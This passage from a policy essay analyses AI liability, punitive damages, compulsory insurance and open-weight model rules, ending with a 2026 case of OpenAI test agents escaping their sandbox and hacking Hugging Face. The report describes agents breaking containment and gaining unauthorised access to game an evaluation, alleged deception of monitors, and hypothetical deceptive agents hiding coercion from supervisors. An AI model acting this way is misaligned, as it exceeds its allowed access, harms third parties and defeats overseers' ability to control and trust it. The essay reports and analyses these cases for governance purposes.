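Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $200 million safety measure would remove the risk. The expected harm is

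0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

so the measure is well worth its cost to society. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion. Its expected loss is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million,

and it saves $150 million by skipping the measure. Liability alone would persuade it only if its assets exceeded $200 billion.

Shavell points out that such a company also takes on projects it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

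The problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes due care owes no damages even if an accident happens. If the $200 million measure only halved the risk, a developer under strict liability would adopt it only if its assets exceeded $400 billion, while under negligence the threshold would be $200 billion. A developer with $50 billion would skip the measure under either rule.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) used figures from mid-2025 to conclude that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment, that smaller start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors gave them more money. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, although investors valued it at $300 billion. A $1 trillion judgment would exceed the net assets Trout found at any of these companies.

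Nobody could sue for damages over human extinction, or over a disaster that stopped the legal system from working. The developer's owners would suffer too, but law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that this deters them far too little. A company might accept a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world for a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion, because its owners would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

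### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Weil's solution is to charge developers for such risks when their systems cause smaller accidents. He would use punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation for the victim's loss:

1. An AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, in a way that suggests it could have been far worse.
2. The jury estimates how likely a catastrophe too large to compensate was when the developer trained or released the system, and multiplies that chance by the size of the harm.
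3. The developer pays this amount to the victims of the smaller accident, in addition to their compensation.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. If the jury finds that the system also had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, and each patient receives an extra $20 million.

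This charge covers the full risk only if a smaller accident was bound to happen. If the chance was 10 percent, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct for this. One victim's punitive damages are

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, *C*ₚ is the victim's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the system. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's injury relates to the catastrophe, and we can set it to 1 for now.

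For the developer with $50 billion in assets, *N* is $1 billion. Suppose its model also has a 5 percent chance of injuring 100 people by $100,000 each. Then *C*ₜ is 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000, and each victim receives

$1 billion × ($100,000 / $500,000) = $200 million.

The total is $20 billion, which the developer can pay. A 5 percent chance of paying it costs $1 billion on average, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. If the $200 million measure would prevent both kinds of accident, the developer now has good reason to take it.

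Weil suggests that juries could simply use the harm a system has actually done as *C*ₜ. In this case, the victims would then receive only $1 billion in total, and the developer would expect to pay $50 million in punitive damages, so it would skip the measure again.

*E*ₚ measures how much the precautions against a victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ across all compensable injuries. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. A victim of a deceptive agent might therefore receive five times as much as an equally injured victim of an honest mistake.

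### Whether there would be enough warnings

The scheme depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a warning case is 5 percent and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent, there are 50 warning cases for each catastrophe, so the developer's liability in each warning case has to be a fiftieth of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. With only ten warning cases per catastrophe, the liability in each would have to be $100 billion, twice what the developer owns. The chance of a warning case would then be 1 percent, so the developer's expected payment would be at most 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million. That would still justify the $200 million measure, but not an $800 million one that society would also want.

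Weil accepts this limit. He thinks 1,000 warnings per catastrophe would be enough for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but ten might be too few. The most worrying case is a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, since it would give no warning. Weil replies that a model might also try and fail, for example by defrauding people to gather resources and then being shut down, and that the threat of liability works as long as developers expect such cases.

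Developers might also prevent the warnings without reducing the danger, for example by training a model to avoid small frauds that victims would notice while leaving its hidden aims unchanged. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that the formula should give heavy weight to *E*ₚ. The formula also raises the award in each remaining case as warnings become rarer. But a developer that eliminated every warning case would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its model remained.

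### Juries, tiny probabilities and the Constitution

A jury would have to estimate the probability of a very unlikely event. If one expert estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and another estimates a 1-in-100,000 chance, the expected harm, *N*, is $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Weil suggests using model evaluations to narrow the range. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it and the chance that a capable model would do so. If those chances were 10 percent and 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe by that route would be 0.1 percent. The total expected harm from all the routes would be a minimum estimate, because evaluators may have missed some routes.

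Weil argues that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and must make them before an accident has revealed anything about the system. He also thinks juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average. This second reply is weaker when awards approach a company's total assets. If the correct award is $40 billion and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion, they are right on average. But a developer with $50 billion in assets would pay only $30 billion on average.

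American law is a larger obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer that followed good practice would rarely have shown either. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation in Weil's drug trial and 2,000 times in the example with the formula. The Court had been more permissive in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where it upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss and several justices considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done.

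Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to remove the malice requirement on their own. Legislatures could remove it, and a statute would also warn developers of the possible penalty, which might ease some of the constitutional concern. No state appears to have passed such a law.

### Compulsory insurance

A developer with liability insurance pays for part of the risk before anyone is hurt. The insurer estimates the risk, sets a premium and promises to pay victims up to a limit. It can inspect the developer, charge less for better safeguards, or refuse to cover a company that does not monitor its AI agents. It could also hire outside evaluators like those who already test models.

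Whether insurance makes a developer more careful depends on how well the insurer can observe the developer's precautions. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares insurers who can observe a customer's precautions with those who cannot. Suppose a strictly liable developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 billion loss. A safety measure would cut that chance to 0.2 percent.

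| | What the measure saves the developer | Takes it for $100 million? | Takes it for $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $40 million in expected damages | No | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can check the measure | $160 million in premiums | Yes | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot check it | Nothing | No | No |

An insurer that cannot check a developer's precautions can make harm more likely, because it takes over the developer's losses without giving the developer a new reason to prevent them. An insurer could fairly easily verify that a data centre requires two people to approve each copy of a model's weights, but it would be much harder to tell whether safety training had removed a model's tendency to deceive.

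The developer would not voluntarily buy full cover. Without the measure, a fair premium would be $200 million, but the developer's small assets limit its own expected loss to $50 million. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) therefore proposes that the law require insurance. He argues that insurers would judge developers more honestly than auditors do, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run.

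But insurers can be judgment-proof too. Trout estimates that one company can insure at most about $20 billion, and Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. An insurer that can lose at most $20 billion would price a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at $20 million, although the expected harm is $1 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so one such disaster would use up nearly all of it. Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

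### What insurers offer now

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and neither include nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 property and casualty insurers asked state regulators this year to let them exclude AI. The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to.

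A few insurers are instead attaching conditions to cover. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But these specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. CSIS notes that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

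In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think worries about insurability are exaggerated. They expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance grew from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This seems plausible for common losses such as a chatbot's bad advice. It is less convincing for catastrophes because, according to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

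### Whether insurers make companies safer

Trout says nobody disputes that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but people disagree about how often. Fire insurers supported the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and car insurers fund crash tests that have influenced vehicle design. In other cases, insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only superficially or hide information.

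Some of the best statistical evidence, also from car insurance, is discouraging. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory, and found that insurance increased traffic deaths. Drivers differ from AI developers in many ways, but the result fits Shavell's warning about customers whose care an insurer cannot observe.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. CSIS credits insurers with shaping how companies protect their computers, but says the market never developed a good way to verify those protections. A company could therefore get cover by describing its security well.

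Trout proposes a compulsory insurance scheme designed to avoid these failures. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover only catastrophic risks. It would have no rivals to undercut and could afford to build expertise on a few companies. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it did not fund the research.

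### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a similar system for American nuclear power. It pays for an accident in layers, shown here with approximate figures for 2024:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all large reactors, after the accident | $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
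| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress decides on further compensation | No fixed amount |

The second layer gives every operator a reason to care about safety at other plants. A comparable AI scheme might make five developers pay up to $50 billion each after a catastrophe caused by any of them. A 0.1 percent chance of such a catastrophe at one developer would cost each of the five $50 million on average. Eliminating that risk would save them $250 million in total, so they could profitably press that developer to take the $200 million measure, or pay for it themselves.

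After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded an institute through which they began to inspect one another's plants. However, they also feared for their industry's reputation, and government regulation became stricter at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the insurance scheme.

Weil supports shared payments but objects to the cap. He thinks a cap, which leaves the public with the largest losses, makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims. Regulators also know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody knows how to make an AI system of any capability safe. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop like Price-Anderson for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. The backstop would help victims, but it would give developers no extra reason to be careful unless they paid for it according to their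 risk.

### What would still need direct rules

Liability and compulsory insurance could replace some detailed safety rules where a developer and its insurer can pay for the losses. The insurer would choose which precautions to require, and could change them faster than a legislature could. Punitive damages might make this approach work for somewhat larger harms, if the law changed and smaller incidents that warn of such harms were common.

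Liability could not replace preventive rules for a catastrophe that comes without warning. A developer would have little financial reason to prevent one, so a government would have to require the safeguards directly or forbid the model's release. Liability also does little when a developer cannot defend itself, for example against a foreign government trying to steal its model weights. To prevent such theft, Weil would accept security rules together with direct government help.

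Compulsory insurance would need some expert regulation. Weil wrote in 2024 that regulators would have to estimate the maximum harm each system was likely to cause. If they set the minimum cover at $100 million for a model that could do $20 billion of damage, the insurer would have only $100 million at stake and little reason to look for the larger danger. Weil's 2026 proposal has the government set the minimum, though he argues that this would not require officials to judge which models are safe.

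## Open-weight models and developers in other countries

A court can order a developer to change its product, and an insurer can refuse to cover the developer, but neither can do much about a model that thousands of people have already copied. Many of the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM).

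### What a developer gives up

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so they can monitor for misuse, ban customers, fix weak filters or withdraw a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can also remove safeguards that are part of the model, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models in 2026, their safeguards barely hindered the tests.

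If a regulator orders a developer that keeps its model's weights private to add a filter, the developer can apply it to every customer at once. An open-weight developer can only add the filter to new versions, and people can keep using the old ones. Rules for open-weight models therefore have to apply mainly before the weights are published.

### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models have consistently been less capable than the best closed ones. Researchers measure the gap by how much earlier a closed model reached the same level.

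| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| AISI, cyber abilities, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber abilities, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |

AISI's 2026 estimate comes mostly from GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. CAISI, the American testing body, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

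It is not clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber abilities, but the general lag reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* grew slightly. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month lag Epoch reported could be closer to eight months.

A safeguard that only closed developers use may therefore keep a given cyber ability from criminals for about half a year. In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber ability to date in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match these two between August and November, but AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether they will.

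Half a year is enough time for a hospital that can repair its systems in three months, but not for one that needs a year. Sometimes defenders have much less time. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### One model under each mechanism

Suppose a Chinese company with no offices abroad trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It publishes the weights on Hugging Face under a free licence. A German insurer uses one copy to help price health insurance, and an American company builds a coding assistant on another. A criminal removes the safeguards from a third copy and uses it to shut down an American hospital's computers.

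| Who could act | Whom they can reach | Who or what stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission and national authorities | The insurer; the developer, if it wants to do business in the EU | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| A US state | The American company | The developer, in practice |
| A court | The American company and the insurer; the criminal, if police find him | The developer's assets in China |
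| Hugging Face | People who have not yet downloaded the model | Everyone who has a copy |
| A chip supplier | The developer, when it trains its next model | The published model |

The model was trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer doesn't have to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates the model. The AI Act also exempts developers of free, open models below that threshold from most documentation requirements and from having to appoint a representative in the EU. Designation would end these exemptions, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

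The insurer is easier to regulate. Pricing health insurance is a high-risk use under the Act, so the insurer will have duties from December 2027. It would take on the model developer's duties only if it modified the model using more than a third of the original training compute. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute.

The model's training compute is about one-seventeenth of the threshold in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so none of those laws would cover it. An attorney general could still sue the American company under consumer-protection law, for example if it falsely advertised its assistant as secure.

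The hospital would probably want to sue the developer, but an American court would first have to decide whether it had jurisdiction over a foreign company that had only put a file online. If the hospital won, it would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. It could sue the American company more easily, but that company's assistant played no part in the attack. If the assistant had deleted a customer's files, the customer could sue the American company.

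Hugging Face could act fastest against an open-weight model, by deleting its page or checking who downloads it, but people who already had the weights could still share them elsewhere. Cloud companies that run the model for customers have more control, because they can monitor requests and add filters much as the developer of a closed model would. A criminal can avoid that monitoring and filtering by running his own copy.

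Once a model's weights are published, a chip supplier can only affect later models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The November rule on foreign data centres may already be slowing Chinese developers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said the rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from its expected November release to early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

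These are anonymous predictions, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei to use Chinese chips. A delay would give defenders more time, but it would not necessarily lead to better safeguards on the model.

### Finding the users

A government can regulate domestic companies that use a foreign model, but officials often do not know which companies do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi.

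The administration has considered making companies disclose such use on their websites. This would help customers and officials find affected products, but would not require anyone to test the models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described procurement bans and technical defences as the main American response so far. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

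### What China requires

Chinese developers face binding rules, most of which concern services offered to the public in China. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawful training data and remove illegal content. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

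Official technical guidance from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for the model to answer at least 90 percent of a sample acceptably. Much of this testing concerns forbidden political content, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a hospital. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so the developer in the example might not be covered if it published weights only for foreign users.

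The Chinese government may soon close part of this gap. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Commerce Ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. China's economic planning agency said in November that it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

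An export ban could stop the hypothetical developer before it published anything, and Chinese authorities could punish the developer because its staff and assets are in China. However, the ban's aim may be partly strategic. One analyst told Ding and Anderson that the Chinese government increasingly sees cyber capabilities as assets to control. A ban with that aim might do little to protect people inside China.

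### What Chinese developers do voluntarily

Zhipu was among the companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that included testing models for dangers.

Some Chinese developers have recently taken more precautions when releasing models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model in August. These steps followed signals from the Chinese government, so they are not purely voluntary.

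Removing an ability from a model before publishing it should protect people better than training the model to refuse, because users cannot simply switch the ability back on. A security review offers less protection, since Epoch produced its Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had reviewed.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as well as European researchers, surveyed how prepared 24 countries are. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for governing open-source AI or for reporting incidents. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing models before deployment and keeping a way to shut them down, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people have downloaded.

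### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described it as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

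The leaders planned to meet again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the two governments settled these questions in Shenzhen.

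The United States and China plan to set up a channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. In the United States, the new reporting duties come from states, so a company covered by California's law reports to the state's emergency office rather than the federal government.

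The channel would also help less with open-weight models. Unlike Anthropic, which can see how customers use its closed models, Zhipu cannot see how people use downloaded copies of GLM, so it may have nothing to report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

### Arguments over restricting open weights

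The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that a developer that has underestimated a danger cannot withdraw them after publication, as it could with a closed model. Criminals use open-weight models. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

Low prices add to the concern. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. Low prices also help defenders and ordinary businesses, and they put pressure on the large closed developers to charge less.

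AISI acknowledges that open weights have other benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and the developer cannot suddenly change or withdraw the model. Outside researchers can study the model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. Gomes adds that most countries cannot train a frontier model, and cites a 2024 study that found AI chips for rent in only 30 countries. A smaller open-weight model can run on an ordinary server and lets people elsewhere adapt AI to their own language and laws.

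Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because criminal groups can change tactics within a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. He objects specifically to publishing models with dangerous capabilities, a position that would still allow most open-weight models.

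Gomes warns that bans without a supervised alternative may push people towards channels that nobody monitors. He cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that office workers ignore bans when a tool is convenient, but it is weaker evidence of whether a ban would stop a criminal from obtaining a dangerous model that no one had published.

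A restriction on publishing dangerous models, like an agreement to slow down, works only if it covers nearly every capable developer. If six companies could publish a dangerous model and each independently had an 80 percent chance of withholding it, the chance that all six would withhold it would be 26 percent. A law in one country that made three of them certain to withhold it would raise that chance only to 51 percent (0.8³).

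### Would developers move?

There appears to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters to escape a safety rule, although opponents of strict rules often warn that developers will move to a more lenient country. But some training has moved in response to American export controls, and Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers do.

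Customers can also switch to a foreign developer. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, but The Straits Times attributes Chinese models' growing popularity with American companies to low prices and adequate performance. After the US government delayed Anthropic for two weeks, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reported a warning that American restrictions might help Chinese rivals. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of four months or more, though repeated delays could matter.

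Moving would not free a company from rules that depend on where it sells. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, so it would still cover OpenAI after a move to Singapore unless OpenAI also gave up its European customers. An open-weight developer with no paying customers in Europe would lose much less by leaving the EU market. It would still need a country willing to let it publish, and even China, home to many leading open-weight developers, may become stricter, as its draft export ban suggests.

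## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 under each mechanism

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a fairly easy test of the mechanisms that existed in 2026. OpenAI is an American company and had kept the models' weights private, so regulators faced none of the obstacles they would face with a foreign or open-weight developer. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion within days.

### The attack

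From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It had left out safeguards that it builds into its public models, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for secret information to "cheat the evaluation". METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

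Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### The companies' responses

The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaviour quickly. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

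On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own findings. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

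Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses probably cost more than any fine in the state safety laws, since even a short delay to a major model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI also acted only after another company had discovered the failure, so its pauses are weak evidence of what it would do about a failure that only its staff knew about.

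### The governments' responses

On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois called on developers to agree on a pace of development that third parties would verify. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

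On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, was investigating the whole AI industry. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, although Myrow describes it as a response to the attack. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended. In those weeks OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test.

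### Why SB 53 did not apply

OpenAI is a large frontier developer under SB 53, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and there are no reports that the attack physically hurt anyone.

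The clause on deception is harder to rule out, because it does not require harm. In its lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This allegation is about OpenAI's models in general, so it does not contradict what the state said about the July attack. But if the state proved it, other incidents might turn out to have been reportable.

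Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach a third party's security.

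A wider duty to report would have added little here because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. It would have mattered more for incidents that no victim announced. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. California learned the number through an investigation that might never have begun if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion.

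### California's allegations

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold them. According to the state, the company actually used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped.

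The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, and that in June they accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the figure of more than 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden website and one that broke into a company could both count as a loss of control. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the cases.

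That dispute is part of the suit. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times.

### The two legal claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a safety promise was fraudulent, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on it or lost money.

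OpenAI might argue that its safety statements were part of a public debate, which the Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court rejected a similar defence. Nike had publicly denied that its suppliers mistreated workers, and the court held that a company can be liable for false statements about its own operations if it makes them to promote sales.

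The second claim is for public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

A nuisance claim lets a court order a company to remove a danger without calculating each person's loss. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring former lead paint manufacturers to pay for removing the paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was hazardous. The paint was still a danger when the court ruled, whereas the attack on Hugging Face is over. OpenAI could argue that its new safeguards have removed the risk, so the state will probably need evidence from the other incidents to show that the risk continues.

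The state does not appear to rely on SB 53, since the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions. However, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of the company's published safety framework, the failure would also violate SB 53, and the state could use that violation as evidence of an unlawful business practice.

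### What the state wants

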